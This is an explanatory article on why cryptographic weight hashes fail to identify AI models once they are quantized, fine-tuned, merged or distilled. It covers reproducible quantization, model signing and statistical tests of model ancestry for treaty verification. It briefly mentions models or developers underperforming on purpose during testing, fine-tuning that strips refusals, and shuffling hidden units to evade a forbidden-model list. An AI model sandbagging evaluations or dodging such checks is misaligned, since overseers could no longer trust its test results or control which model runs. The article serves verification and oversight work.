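# Fine-Tuned, Merged, Distilled and Altered AI Models as a Problem for Hash-Based Identity

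## What a weight hash identifies, and the ways a model can change

Hash-based identity means identifying an AI model by its cryptographic hash, a short number that a public formula produces from the model's file. Anyone who applies the formula to the same file gets the same number, and changing even one bit of the file gives a different number. The method is attractive when one party has to check which model another is running. An auditor can compare the hash of the model on a company's server with the hash of the model the company submitted for testing, and a treaty could list the hash of each model that states may operate.

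People usually change the models on such lists. They compress a model to run on a smaller machine, train it further for a particular job, average its weights with those of other models, or use its answers to train a new one. Each of these operations produces a new file whose hash is on no list. Somebody then has to decide, without help from the hash, whether the new file still counts as the listed model.

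Current AI models are neural networks. A neural network consists of a plan of arithmetic operations (its architecture) and a large set of numbers that the operations use (its weights). To train a network, the developer starts with random weights and adjusts them repeatedly until the network's outputs are good. The developer then saves the weights in one or more files. A model with eight billion weights, small by present standards, takes up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight.

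### Hashes and commitments

The US standards agency NIST specifies SHA-256, the most common hash function, in its *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2012). SHA-256 turns an input of almost any length into a 256-bit digest. NIST calls such a function secure because it is computationally infeasible to find an input that produces a given digest, or to find two different inputs that produce the same digest. Such pairs must exist, since there are far more possible files than digests, but nobody knows how to find one for SHA-256.

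Changing a single bit of a file changes about half the bits of its SHA-256 digest. SHA-256 pads the file and splits it into 512-bit blocks. It starts with a fixed 256-bit value and mixes in the first block through a long series of additions, rotations and logical operations. The result becomes the starting value for the next block, and the value left after the last block is the digest. The mixing spreads a one-bit change across the whole result for that block, and every later block then starts from a different value. The changes in the digest show no pattern that reflects the size or location of the edit, so the digests of two nearly identical files are as different as those of two unrelated files.

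A weight hash is the digest of a weight file's exact bytes. If two weight hashes match, an inspector can assume the files are identical, but if they differ, the inspector learns only that the files differ somewhere.

A commitment is a published value that binds its author to particular weights without revealing them. A bare weight hash mostly meets this definition, because the author cannot later produce other weights with the same digest and nobody can work backwards from the digest to the weights. But anyone with a copy of a public model can hash it and look for a match, so a state that wanted to hide which public model it had adopted could not publish the bare hash. The usual remedy is to put a long random string in front of the weights and hash the two together. The author keeps the string secret until an inspector is entitled to see the weights, then hands over both. More elaborate commitments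 let the author reveal one chosen entry and prove that it belongs to the committed data, while the rest stays hidden. A declared model is one that a party has entered in an official list, usually with a weight hash or a commitment.

### What one flipped bit can do

Developers often store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that came out of Google. One bit holds the sign, eight hold an exponent and seven hold a fraction. Ko, Yeon and colleagues (2026), in *RangeGuard*, a design for containing memory errors in AI chips, give the value of an ordinary bfloat16 number as

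x = (−1)^s × 2^(e − 127) × 1.m

where s is the sign bit, e is the exponent read as a whole number, and 1.m is a binary number from 1 up to 2 whose digits after the point are the fraction bits. Here are two edits of one bit each.

| Starting value | Its bits | Bit to flip | New bits | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 01111111 0000000 | lowest fraction bit | 0 01111111 0000001 | 1.0078125 |
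| 0.5 | 0 01111110 0000000 | highest exponent bit | 0 11111110 0000000 | about 1.7 × 10^38 |

Flipping the lowest bit of a bfloat16 weight of 1.0 adds 1/128, or about 0.8 percent, which would normally have almost no effect on a model's answers. Flipping the highest exponent bit of a weight of 0.5 raises the stored exponent from 126 to 254. The weight goes from 2^−1 to 2^127, which is more than 10^38 and can dominate every later step of the computation. Either edit gives the file a completely new digest, and nobody could tell from the digests which edit was made.

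Ko and colleagues use the formula to show that flipping one fraction bit never changes a number by more than half its size. Flipping an exponent bit multiplies or divides the number by a power of two, which is 2^128 for the highest exponent bit. Numbers smaller than 2 in size have a zero in that position, so the flip makes them enormous (between 1 and 2, the result is infinity or an invalid number). Numbers of 2 and above shrink almost to nothing. Most trained weights are well below 2 in size, so flipping their highest exponent bit usually makes them enormous.

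The same team injected random bit flips into the weights and intermediate results across Llama-3.1-8B, an eight-billion-weight model from Meta, and gave it a multiple-choice test with four options per question. Accuracy dropped noticeably when one bit in ten billion was wrong, or about thirteen flips among the model's weights. At one in a billion, accuracy fell to the level of guessing in all 100 trials. A smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B, lost significant accuracy from a single flip at a critical position.

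*Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) reports that the effect of a bit flip also depends on its position when the fault occurs during computation and leaves the stored weights unchanged. Its main tests used float16, another 16-bit format, which has five exponent bits. When the Phi model answered yes-or-no questions, its accuracy was about 63 percent after a flip in the highest exponent bit and 80 to 93 percent after a flip in any other bit. Most errors faded as the computation continued. Of the formats compared, bfloat16 recovered worst because more of its bits belong to the exponent.

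Both experiments concern accidental changes, so they don't show what an adversary could do by changing a few carefully chosen bits. But they are enough to rule out modifying hash-based lists to tolerate a small number of changed bits. The number of changed bits doesn't measure how much a model has changed, since ten may leave it as it was or wreck it.

### Different files, same function

The opposite case is just as awkward. Take a network with one input x and two hidden units. Each hidden unit multiplies x by its incoming weight and replaces a negative result with zero. The output is the sum of the two results, each multiplied by an outgoing weight. With incoming weights 2 and −1 and outgoing weights 3 and 5, the network computes

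f(x) = 3 × max(0, 2x) + 5 × max(0, −x)

so that f(1) = 6 and f(−2) = 10. Now swap the two hidden units and take their weights along. The file, which read 2, −1, 3, 5, now reads −1, 2, 5, 3, and its hash is different. The function is

f(x) = 5 × max(0, −x) + 3 × max(0, 2x)

which is the same sum in another order, and gives the same output for every x.

In *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) trace this observation to work by Hecht-Nielsen in 1990 and survey the many others like it. A layer with ten hidden units has 3,628,800 possible orders, and one with 4,096 units has more than 10^13,000. In the small network above, someone could also double a unit's incoming weight and halve its outgoing weight (4 and 1.5 in place of 2 and 3) without changing the output. Zhao and colleagues note that in the attention layers of language models, one can multiply one weight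 matrix by any invertible matrix and undo the effect in its neighbour. On real hardware the outputs may differ slightly, though not enough to matter for most purposes, because chips round after each addition and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit of a long sum.

A model file's hash can change even when every weight keeps its value. The file usually contains more than weights. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) explains that a file in GGUF, a popular format for compressed models, also holds the tokenizer (the table that splits text into units), a conversation template and descriptive metadata. Correcting a typing error in the description gives the file a new hash. So does converting the weights from bfloat16 to the standard 32-bit format, which appends sixteen zero bits to each number, doubling its length without changing its value.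 A treaty could avoid these problems by defining the hash over the weights alone, in a prescribed order and number format, but swapping units would still change the hash.

Hashes work far better for a list of permitted models than for a list of forbidden ones. Anyone can evade a list of forbidden models by shuffling a model on it, because the copy's hash no longer matches. A shuffled copy of a permitted model also fails to match, but this inconveniences honest users and does little harm to security.

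### Making one model from another

The edits so far have been artificial. In practice, people change models for ordinary reasons, using a handful of techniques. A model made with any of these techniques is a derivative, and the model it came from is its base model.

- Quantization stores the weights with fewer bits, often 4 where there were 16, so that the model fits in less memory. Nearly every weight moves slightly through rounding.
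- Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model, usually on much less data than the original training. It can teach a model legal vocabulary or remove its habit of refusing dangerous requests.
- A merge computes new weights by combining those of two or more models, in the simplest case by averaging them entry by entry. The result has several parents.
- Pruning removes weights, or whole units, that contribute little to the output.
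- Direct editing changes selected weights by calculation, for instance to replace one fact that the model has learned.
- Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student copies no weights and may have a different size and architecture.

In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) treat these techniques as a safety problem for models whose weights anyone can download. They cite research in which pruning, merging, quantization and distillation each weakened a model's safety, and thousands of text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. They note that even for a model that resists thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, the attack may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. A single cheap modification can therefore produce a derivative that differs from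 its base model in safety, the property a regulator cares about.

Fine-tuning can also leave the original file unchanged. The fine-tuner saves only a compact version of the difference between the derivative's weights and the base model's, and adds it to the base weights when the model loads. The base file on disk then passes any hash check, although the model in the chip's memory is different. Whether an inspector detects the change therefore depends on when they compute the hash and what data it covers.

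### Three meanings of "the same model"

Casper and colleagues describe model tracing as an attempt to answer "What model is this?" and "What modifications has it undergone since its original release?" Both questions are harder than they look because people may mean any of three things by "the same model."

People who call two models "the same" may mean that their weights are identical byte for byte, which they can check by comparing weight hashes. They may instead mean that one model's weights descend from the other's through some chain of changes, called the model's lineage. Researchers look for this descent with statistical tests or with a weight fingerprint, a summary of the weights that is meant to stay similar when someone modifies the model. People may also mean that the models behave the same way, which they can test by giving both models the same inputs and comparing the outputs,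 perhaps condensed into a behavioural fingerprint. Behavioural similarity is a matter of degree, and two models that agree on a thousand questions may differ on the next.

The answers come apart as soon as one applies them to particular cases.

| What happened | Same bytes? | Same ancestry? | Same behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone swapped hidden units | No | Yes | Yes |
| Someone saved the weights in another format | No | Yes | Yes |
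| Quantization to 4 bits | No | Yes | Usually close |
| Fine-tuning that removes refusals | No | Yes | No, on the requests that matter |
| Merge | No | Yes, with several parents | Varies |
| Distillation | No | No | Partly, by design |
| Same file, different instructions or surrounding software | Yes | Yes | Not necessarily |

The right meaning depends on the rule's purpose. A company that suspects a rival of copying its weights wants to know the ancestry of the rival's model, while a government worried about dangerous abilities wants to know how a model behaves, regardless of its ancestry.

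### Why verification proposals use hashes

Behaviour is the hardest of the three to establish. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, ask how two rival governments could check each other's AI projects. They warn that testers may fail to bring out a model's full abilities, and that developers, or the models themselves, may underperform on purpose. Test results are also useless if the tested model is not the one in use. A hash addresses only this last problem. It lets an inspector confirm that two models are identical without seeing the weights of either, a check that a state might tolerate from an adversary.

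One proposal is to match the weight hash at training, evaluation and deployment. The model runs inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that runs only approved code and shields its contents from outsiders. The chip hashes the model's code and weights as it runs them and signs the result with a private key that never leaves the hardware. An inspector then compares the signed hash from the evaluation with the one from deployment. Because the hash covers what the chip is running, a fine-tuner could not add a weight difference at loading time without being detected.

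To link the deployed weights to their training, a verifier would re-run parts of the training and compare the hash of the resulting weights with the hash of the deployed weights. Unless the re-run reproduces the original weights bit for bit, the hashes will not match, and an honest developer will appear to have cheated.

Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of matching hashes as "Medium" and estimate that it would take one to four years from November 2024 to design and put in place. "Medium" means that some new technology is necessary, but that fewer than 200 experts could probably produce it in a year. They considered the technique solved in principle and close to ready, but had doubts about the hardware. NVIDIA's H100 chips could at the time run a protected environment only on a single chip, and nobody had shown that existing chips would withstand attack by a determined state. The same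 check is possible without protected hardware, but it is easier to fake. All these ratings assume political will on the scale of the American response to the attacks of September 11, 2001. Scher and Thiergart have low confidence in most of their estimates, so the rating is best read as an informed guess that there is no fundamental obstacle.

A larger difficulty is that requiring an exact match may be too strict. Developers often alter a model between the version that outside testers see and the version that customers get, so the hashes differ for innocent reasons. Scher and Thiergart distinguish between checking whether model X is the same as model Y and checking whether X is a derivative of Y with only a small number of changes. For the second, they suggest a cryptographically secure audit trail, which is a signed record of each version and each change, much like version control. They also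 rate this "Medium", at one to three years, and mention that routine efficiency improvements would be awkward to record. They don't specify what counts as a small number of changes, and the drafters of a treaty limiting further training would have to set a figure.

They also consider checking the deployed model's behaviour directly, by repeating the original evaluations and seeing whether the results are similar enough. This method could be ready in under a year, but it requires outsiders to be able to query the model, and they doubt that states would allow this for their most advanced systems.

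### Model signing

Treaty verification is still only a proposal, but software companies already use hashes to protect the models they distribute. Google, together with NVIDIA and the security firm HiddenLayer, has released a stable version of a model signing library through the Open Source Security Foundation. The publisher hashes every file in the model, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. A user who recomputes the hashes and checks the signature learns who published the model and that nobody has altered it since. The library recommends a service called Sigstore, which ties each signature to a verified login, so developers don't have to guard a secret key for years. Sigstore also records each signature in a public log, which prevents a publisher from secretly giving different users different models.

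Google describes three typical stages in a model's life, often handled by different companies. One company trains a large general model, another fine-tunes it, and a third builds it into a product. Google wants users to verify the model's signature at each handover, including when the model enters further training. This protects the input to fine-tuning, but the output is a new set of files that needs a new signature from whoever did the fine-tuning. The two signatures don't show that one model came from the other, or how much it changed. Google lists fuller tamper-proof records of a model's history among its future goals.

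Liu and Tsai show that this gap is wide for people who run models on their own computers. The developer signs the full-precision weights, but these users mostly run a quantized file made by a third party. The third party could sign that file too, which would prove who made it but not that it is a faithful compression of the signed weights, since someone who had planted a hidden flaw could also produce a valid signature. The only sure check is to repeat the compression and see whether the bytes match. For the 198 popular compressed models in their census, no publisher had recorded enough to do this from the record alone.

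## Compressed copies of 198 popular model files

People quantize models mainly so that they fit on ordinary computers. In *Which Quantization Should I Use?*, Kurt (2026) compressed Llama-3.1-8B from 16 gigabytes to about 5 with a common 4-bit format. The model's average score on five benchmarks fell from 69.47 to 69.15, and it produced text nearly twice as fast on a CPU alone. A 3-bit format made the file about a gigabyte smaller still, but cut the model's score on school mathematics problems from 77.6 to 68.3. Most people who run models on their own machines use 4-bit compression or something close to it.

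A list that contains only the hash of the 16-bit file excludes all of these copies. A developer who tested the 16-bit version and then served a 4-bit one would also fail the hash comparison that Scher and Thiergart describe. An alternative is to check how a model was made. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes that states declare their models' weights, data and code, and that verifiers confirm the models were produced as declared. For a compressed model, a verifier would have to confirm that the file came from the stated weights by the stated process. Liu and Tsai measured how often an outsider could do this for the files people download today.

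### How quantization rounds the weights

Most of these files come from llama.cpp, open-source software for running models on ordinary hardware. It divides each weight matrix into small blocks and stores a scale s and an offset b for each block. Every weight in the block becomes a whole number q, called its code, and the running model uses

w ≈ s × q + b

In a simple 4-bit format with 32 weights to a block, q runs from 0 to 15. If the weights in a block range from −0.30 to 0.45, fifteen equal steps cover that range with s = 0.05 and b = −0.30. A weight of 0.124 lies 8.48 steps above the bottom, so it rounds to code 8 and becomes 0.10. A tiny change in the scale can move a weight to the next code. With a scale of 0.0498, the same weight would lie 8.51 steps up, round to code 9 and become 0.148.

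The more popular formats group blocks into superblocks of 256 weights and compress the scales too. For these formats, the software chooses each block's scale by trying many candidates and keeping the one with the smallest total rounding error.

Liu and Tsai identify five inputs that together fix the resulting file:

- The source weights, usually a 16-bit GGUF file that the publisher converted from the developer's original.
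- The recipe, which assigns a number format to each weight matrix. A label such as Q4_K_M names a standard mix of formats, but publishers often adjust the mix without changing the label.
- The calibration data, if any. The publisher runs the model on sample text and records which weights matter most, and the scale search then tries harder to preserve those.
- The other components, such as the tokenizer and conversation template.
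- The build environment, meaning the release of llama.cpp, the compiler that turned it into a working program, the compiler's settings and the type of processor.

The build environment matters because it can affect rounding. Some processors can compute a × b + c in one operation and round once, while others round after the multiplication and again after the addition. With three significant digits, 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60 gives 0.0088 with one rounding and 0.01 with two. A compiler setting called floating-point contraction determines whether the program uses the combined operation. When two candidate scales are almost equally good, the rounding difference can change which one the program chooses, and this may change the codes in that block.

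Liu and Tsai compressed one model into four formats on an Apple computer with an arm64 processor and on a PC with an x86 processor. Repeated runs on the same machine always gave the same bytes. With default settings, the two machines produced identical files for only one format, but with contraction turned off, they did so for all four. Turning it off raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 10.744 to 10.750, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. A proposal to turn contraction off by default in llama.cpp was still open in September 2026.

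### The census

In August 2026 Liu and Tsai took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. Two had no weight file, which left 198 repositories from 61 publishers. They chose one file from each, preferably in the Q4_K_M format, and examined its header and the publisher's description page (the model card). A file passed if an outsider could obtain its source weights and any calibration data, and find a record of the software version and build environment.

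None of the 198 files passed. Outsiders could get the source weights and calibration data for 148 of them, or for 111 on a stricter count that ignores weights held only in the base model's repository. But no publisher had fully recorded the build environment. The GGUF format has no standard field for it, so Liu and Tsai also searched the model cards. Nineteen cards listed the llama.cpp release, but none listed the compiler, processor type or contraction setting used for the compression.

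The files were bound to score zero on metadata because the format has nowhere to put the missing information. A verifier can still try to rebuild a file by guessing at likely environments until the hashes match, which works for at least three of the 198. For 44 of the files, which use other formats, nobody has yet shown that the environment makes a difference. Experience with ordinary software suggests how much better records could help. The Debian project, which distributes a version of Linux, spent a decade on the problem, and its tests can now reproduce more than 96 percent of the packages in one of its releases.

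### Rebuilding eight files

Liu and Tsai then tried to rebuild files from four of the repositories. All four belong to one publisher, who discloses more than most publishers do, including the source weights, the calibration file and the llama.cpp release. The models come from Alibaba's Qwen family and range from 0.8 billion to 7 billion weights. For each model, Liu and Tsai rebuilt a 4-bit and an 8-bit file, and they counted a rebuild as successful only if every bit of the weight data matched.

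| Information used | Files matched on x86 | Files matched on arm64 |
|---|---|---|
| Model card and the files it names | 1 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| The same, plus the exact recipe | 7 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| The same, plus the recipe, with contraction off | 7 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

The model cards left out the recipe, but a verifier can recover it from the header of the published file, which gives the format of each matrix. In files labeled Q4_K_M, the publisher had kept some matrices at 32 bits and stored others at five, six or eight bits. Liu and Tsai also rebuilt all 23 published compressed versions of the smallest model. They matched none using the label alone and all 23 using the recipe.

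The one failure on x86 was the 4-bit file of the largest model. It came from an older release of llama.cpp that compiles differently depending on the machine's processor. Liu and Tsai tried six configurations without finding the right one. On arm64, two of the 8-bit files also failed, each because blocks of zeros in a single matrix had different codes on the two processors. The codes all stand for zero, so the models compute the same thing, but a hash check would still reject the rebuilt files.

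When Liu and Tsai recomputed one model's calibration data from the same sample text, none of the 186 entries exactly matched the published file. The typical difference was about one part in 18,000, but it changed 141 of the model's 335 weight matrices after compression. A publisher therefore has to release the calibration file itself, with its hash, and not just name the sample text.

Better records also help with checking a model's outputs. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) ran language models on NVIDIA chips and got identical results each time, as long as the chip type, the software, the number format, the way the work was split between chips and the number of requests processed together stayed the same. The exceptions came from a few routines that add numbers in whatever order they arrive. Cankaya has treaties between rival states in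 mind, and argues that if an operator records these details, no one can blame a suspicious mismatch on rounding.

### Signatures and error limits

A signature on a compressed file identifies who made it but doesn't show that they made it correctly from the signed source. Liu and Tsai therefore propose that the publisher sign a statement of all five inputs, with hashes of the source weights and the calibration file. Independent rebuilders would repeat the compression and post their results in a public log from which nobody can delete entries unnoticed. Users would only have to check the log. The scheme needs just one honest rebuilder, as long as every honest rebuild produces the same bytes.

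Accepting small differences would be more convenient. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026), a draft standard submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, takes this approach. The publisher signs a record with the hashes of the source weights, the compressed file and the compression program, along with the largest and the mean squared error in each layer. Verifiers reject a file whose errors exceed limits that the draft leaves to implementers. The draft has no field for calibration data or compiler settings, so a verifier could not use the record to rebuild the file.

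Liu and Tsai's measurements suggest that such limits would be hard to set. They compared honest rebuilds of a 1.5-billion-weight model and found that switching contraction on or off changed 0.22 percent of the weights, typically by about 1 percent of the standard deviation of the weights in the same matrix. Moving a code by one step shifted its weight about twenty times as far. This gap makes it possible to test for tampering statistically, by counting the weights that have moved by more than a tenth of a standard deviation and raising an alarm if there are too many.

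The number of differences that should count as too many depends on what the verifier knows about the build environment. If the verifier knows which two environments are being compared, the test can detect random one-step edits to as few as 0.02 percent of the weights. A verifier who must allow for all the environments in the study can detect such edits reliably only when they affect at least about 0.2 percent of the weights, so roughly two million edits could pass as rounding differences. Someone who chooses the edits deliberately can evade the test altogether. Exact rebuilding avoids both weaknesses because changing even one code changes the hash.

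### Checking only part of a file

A verifier might hope to save work by rebuilding a random sample of superblocks. The publisher would commit to the compressed file in a way that allows individual superblocks to be opened and compared with the rebuilt ones. Suppose that t of the N superblocks have been altered and the verifier opens k of them. The chance of opening at least one altered superblock is

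P = 1 − C(N − t, k) / C(N, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. If only one superblock has been altered, the fraction equals (N − k)/N and P is simply k/N. To catch that one alteration with 95 percent probability, the verifier must open 95 percent of the file.

A model with seven billion weights has about 27 million superblocks, for which the formula gives these figures:

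| Altered superblocks | Share to open for a 95 percent chance | Number to open |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 percent | 26 million |
| 10 | 26 percent | 7 million |
| 100 | 3 percent | 800,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3 percent | 80,000 |

Sampling is good at detecting widespread tampering but bad at detecting a few edits, which may be all an attacker needs. It also saves less than the table suggests. The verifier needs the source weights behind each opened superblock, and if the developer published only one hash for the whole source file, the verifier has to download all 14 gigabytes to check that those weights are genuine. Liu and Tsai conclude that a verifier who can rebuild the whole file should do so.

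### Faithful copies that don't work

An exact rebuild proves where a file came from, but the file may still be useless. In *Broken on Arrival*, Patodiya (2026) tested 305 files capable of writing code from the official library of Ollama, a popular program for running models at home. Seven of them solved at most six of 164 programming problems. When asked for a one-line function to measure the length of a string, one of the seven produced gibberish that repeated the word "program".

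Patodiya at first suspected that the files were corrupt and rebuilt five of them from the original weights. Every weight matrix matched in all five, so the library had applied its recipe correctly, but the recipe, which used no calibration data, had ruined the models. When Patodiya added calibration data for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, keeping the weights and number formats the same, its scores at three compression levels rose from zero to between 76 and 113 out of 164 problems. The uncalibrated recipe had worked on a smaller model from the same family, so a recipe that works on one model may still fail on another.

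Calibration data can therefore determine whether a model works at all, and the publisher chooses that data. A recorded hash identifies the data used but does not show whether the choice was sensible or well-meant. Rebuilding the compressed file also cannot reveal a flaw in the source weights that appears only after compression, because a correct rebuild reproduces the flaw.

### Listing a compressed copy by its recipe

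A list of declared models can still include compressed copies without giving up exact hashes. Each copy's entry would record the hash of the declared source weights, the format of every matrix, the hash of the calibration file, the other components, the software release and compiler settings, the processor type and the hash of the result. Anyone with the source weights and the calibration file could repeat the compression and check the final hash. Liu and Tsai rebuilt copies of models with up to 14 billion weights on one Apple computer and one PC workstation, so the cost should not deter a regulator. If the source weights are secret, an inspector would have to repeat the compression wherever the owner permits access to them.

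Under this rule, nobody has to decide how much rounding is too much. A 3-bit copy and an 8-bit copy qualify on the same terms, but a copy with one unexplained change does not qualify. Every recipe needs a new entry, and older files whose build environment nobody remembers would have to be compressed again. The rule suits quantization because the process is repeatable and takes little computation. Fine-tuning is harder because it takes more computation and often uses private data, and researchers have turned to cryptographic proofs for it.

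If permission to use a model depends on how it performed in safety tests, the entry also needs test results for the compressed copy. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, calculates how many questions are needed to show that a copy scores within a chosen margin of the original. The number depends mostly on how many answers change under compression, and much less on how difficult the questions are. The list would also have to specify the scoring method. In one of Singh's experiments, changing how the final answer was extracted from the same text raised a model's score on a mathematics test from 23 to 57 percent, a larger change than compression caused anywhere in the study.

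## A statistical test of ancestry on 21 Llama-type models

An inspector can rarely repeat a fine-tuning run the way one can repeat a compression. But an inspector who has the weights of a fine-tuned model and its supposed base model can at least test whether the two share any ancestry.

In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) developed a statistical test for shared ancestry and tried it on 21 models with the architecture of Meta's Llama family. Several organisations have trained models with that architecture from scratch, so two Llama-type models can have the same shape but no ancestry in common.

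The null hypothesis is that the two models come from independent random initializations, meaning that each began training from its own draw of random weights. Writing θ₁ and θ₂ for the weights of the two models, the hypothesis is

H₀: θ₁ and θ₂ are statistically independent

Zhu and colleagues treat only the starting weights as random. They count the training data, their order and every other choice as fixed parts of the training procedure. Two models are therefore independent if each started from its own random weights, even if their developers used the same data. A student distilled from a teacher's answers is also independent of the teacher if each started from its own random weights.

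The test produces a p-value, the probability of finding at least this much similarity if the null hypothesis is true. A very small p-value is strong evidence of shared ancestry.

### Comparing a model with shuffled copies of itself

The raw similarity between two models is hard to interpret because nobody knows in advance how similar two unrelated models should be. Zhu and colleagues get a baseline by shuffling the hidden units of one model, which changes the model's file but not its outputs.

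1. A developer draws the starting weights of all the hidden units in a layer from the same distribution, so every order of the units is equally likely.
2. Standard training methods treat the units alike. If units 1 and 2 had started in each other's places, the same training would have produced the same model with units 1 and 2 swapped.
3. A shuffled copy of the finished model is therefore exactly as likely an outcome of the training run as the model itself. Statisticians call such copies exchangeable.
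4. If the other model is independent, its weights contain no information about the order in which these units happened to fall. The real model should then be no closer to it than the shuffled copies are.
5. If the other model is a fine-tune, its unit 1 is a slightly altered version of this model's unit 1, and so on down the layer. The real order then fits much better than a shuffled one.

The permutation test makes T shuffled copies of the first model and measures how similar each is to the second. If k of the copies are at least as similar as the real model, then

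p = (1 + k) / (T + 1)

with ties broken at random. For independent models, the real one is equally likely to come anywhere in the ranking, so the p-value is exact and doesn't rely on any approximation. With 99 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01, which means that the real model beat all of them.

The proof requires the symmetry in steps 1 and 2 for only one of the two models, so a developer who knows how its own model was trained can test a stranger's model without trusting the stranger's claims about it. The symmetry would fail if the training method set each unit's learning rate by its position, which is unusual. Zhu and colleagues give a slightly more general proof to cover dropout, an older technique that switches off random units during training.

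### From shuffling to rank correlation

To get a p-value of one in a million from the permutation test, a verifier would have to compare about a million shuffled copies, each with billions of weights. Zhu and colleagues avoid this by pairing the hidden units of the two models and checking whether the pairs are in the right order.

In a small example, models A, B and C each have a layer with five hidden units, and each unit has two incoming weights. Model B is a fine-tune of model A, while model C started from its own random weights.

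| Unit | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1) | (2.9, 1.2) | (−1, −2) |
| 2 | (−1, 2) | (−1.1, 2.1) | (1, 3) |
| 3 | (−2, −1) | (−2.1, −0.8) | (2, 0) |
| 4 | (1, −3) | (1.2, −2.9) | (−3, 2) |
| 5 | (2, 2) | (1.8, 2.1) | (2, −2) |

The verifier computes the cosine similarity of every unit in one model with every unit in the other. This is 1 when two lists of weights point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. For unit 1 of A and unit 1 of B it is

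(3 × 2.9 + 1 × 1.2) / (√10 × √9.85) ≈ 0.998

A standard algorithm then finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. It pairs units 1 to 5 of A with the same-numbered units of B, but with units 3, 4, 1, 5 and 2 of C, respectively.

Spearman's rank correlation measures how close such a list is to the natural order. For h units, with d the difference between the positions of two paired units,

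r = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (h × (h² − 1))

For A and B, every d is zero, so r = 1. For A and C, the squared differences are 4, 4, 4, 1 and 9, which add up to 22, so r = 1 − 132/120 = −0.1.

If the models are independent, all 120 possible orders of five units are equally likely. Only one order gives r = 1, so the p-value for A and B is 1/120, or about 0.008. A correlation of −0.1 or higher occurs in 73 of the orders, so the p-value for A and C is about 0.61. The paired units from A and C are quite similar, with cosines between 0.80 and 0.95, because each unit has only two weights. This similarity doesn't affect the p-value, which depends only on the order.

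No shuffled copies are necessary, because the distribution of r under the null hypothesis is the same for any two models with layers of this size. For large layers, the verifier converts r to

t = r × √((h − 2) / (1 − r²))

and looks up the probability in the t-distribution with h − 2 degrees of freedom. A feed-forward layer in the 7-billion-weight Llama models has 11,008 hidden units. At that size even a weak correlation of 0.1 has a probability below 10^−25.

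These models have 32 such layers, and a verifier can shuffle each one separately, so if the models are independent, the 32 p-values are too. Fisher's method combines the p-values by adding up their logarithms. If every layer gave a p-value of 0.2, which is unremarkable for a single layer, the combined p-value would be about 0.0015. Zhu and colleagues ran this rank test on the units' incoming weights and, separately, on their activations, the values the units produce when the model processes text.

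### Results for 210 pairs

The 21 models belong to six families, each descended from a different model that somebody trained from scratch. They form 210 pairs, of which 69 are related and 141 are not. All three tests detected all 69 related pairs. The permutation test, run with 99 copies, gave its minimum of 0.01 each time, and both versions of the rank test gave values too small for a standard 64-bit number to hold. These are some of the results for Llama 2:

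| Model compared with Llama 2 7B | Related? | Permutation test | Rank test, weights | Rank test, activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B (the original) | No | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Amber | No | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.88 |
| OpenLLaMA 7B | No | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| Vicuna 7B v1.5 | Yes | 0.01 | below 10^−307 | below 10^−307 |
| CodeLlama 7B | Yes | 0.01 | below 10^−307 | below 10^−307 |
| Llemma 7B | Yes | 0.01 | below 10^−307 | below 10^−307 |

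Llemma, a mathematics model, is the hardest case in the table. By Zhu and colleagues' count, it was trained on a further 750 billion tokens (word fragments) after Llama 2, equal to 37.5 percent of Llama 2's own training. Its hidden units were still plainly in the same order as Llama 2's.

The p-values for unrelated pairs were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be. A verifier who treated every pair below 0.05 as related would misclassify one unrelated pair in twenty. Related pairs had p-values of 10^−307, so the verifier can set a much lower limit and almost never make this mistake.

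Zhu and colleagues also compared the models' outputs by measuring how much their predictions of the next token differed. Llama 2's predictions differed more from those of its descendant CodeLlama than from those of the original Llama, which is unrelated. Fine-tuning on computer code had changed CodeLlama's behaviour, but its descent was still detectable. Earlier researchers had found that raw distances between weights were also misleading, because they were sometimes larger between related models than between unrelated ones. The same distances worked well when Zhu and colleagues compared them with the distances for shuffled copies.

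To check whether a shared training recipe alone could trigger the tests, the team trained two models with the same architecture on the same dataset, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. They compared the two at four points during training, up to 18 billion tokens. The lowest p-value was 0.027, which is unremarkable among 16.

The rank test also works on larger models. In early 2024 somebody leaked Miqu, a 70-billion-weight model from the French company Mistral. Its p-value against Llama 2 70B was again below 10^−307, so Miqu descends from Llama 2 or shares an ancestor with it. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which has the same architecture as Llama 2 70B but was trained from scratch, had a p-value of 0.57 against the older model.

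### A version for changed architectures

The permutation and rank tests require both models to have the same architecture, with related units still in matching positions. Zhu and colleagues designed another test, which they call robust, for models that don't meet these conditions. It makes two separate alignments of the hidden units and checks whether they agree.

This is possible because each hidden unit in a Llama-type feed-forward layer has two sets of incoming weights. For an input x, the unit computes

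σ(g · x) × (u · x)

where g is its list of gate weights, u its list of up weights, and σ a fixed function that makes the first factor act like a valve. The two sets belong together, and a unit that moves to another position has to take both along or the layer computes something else.

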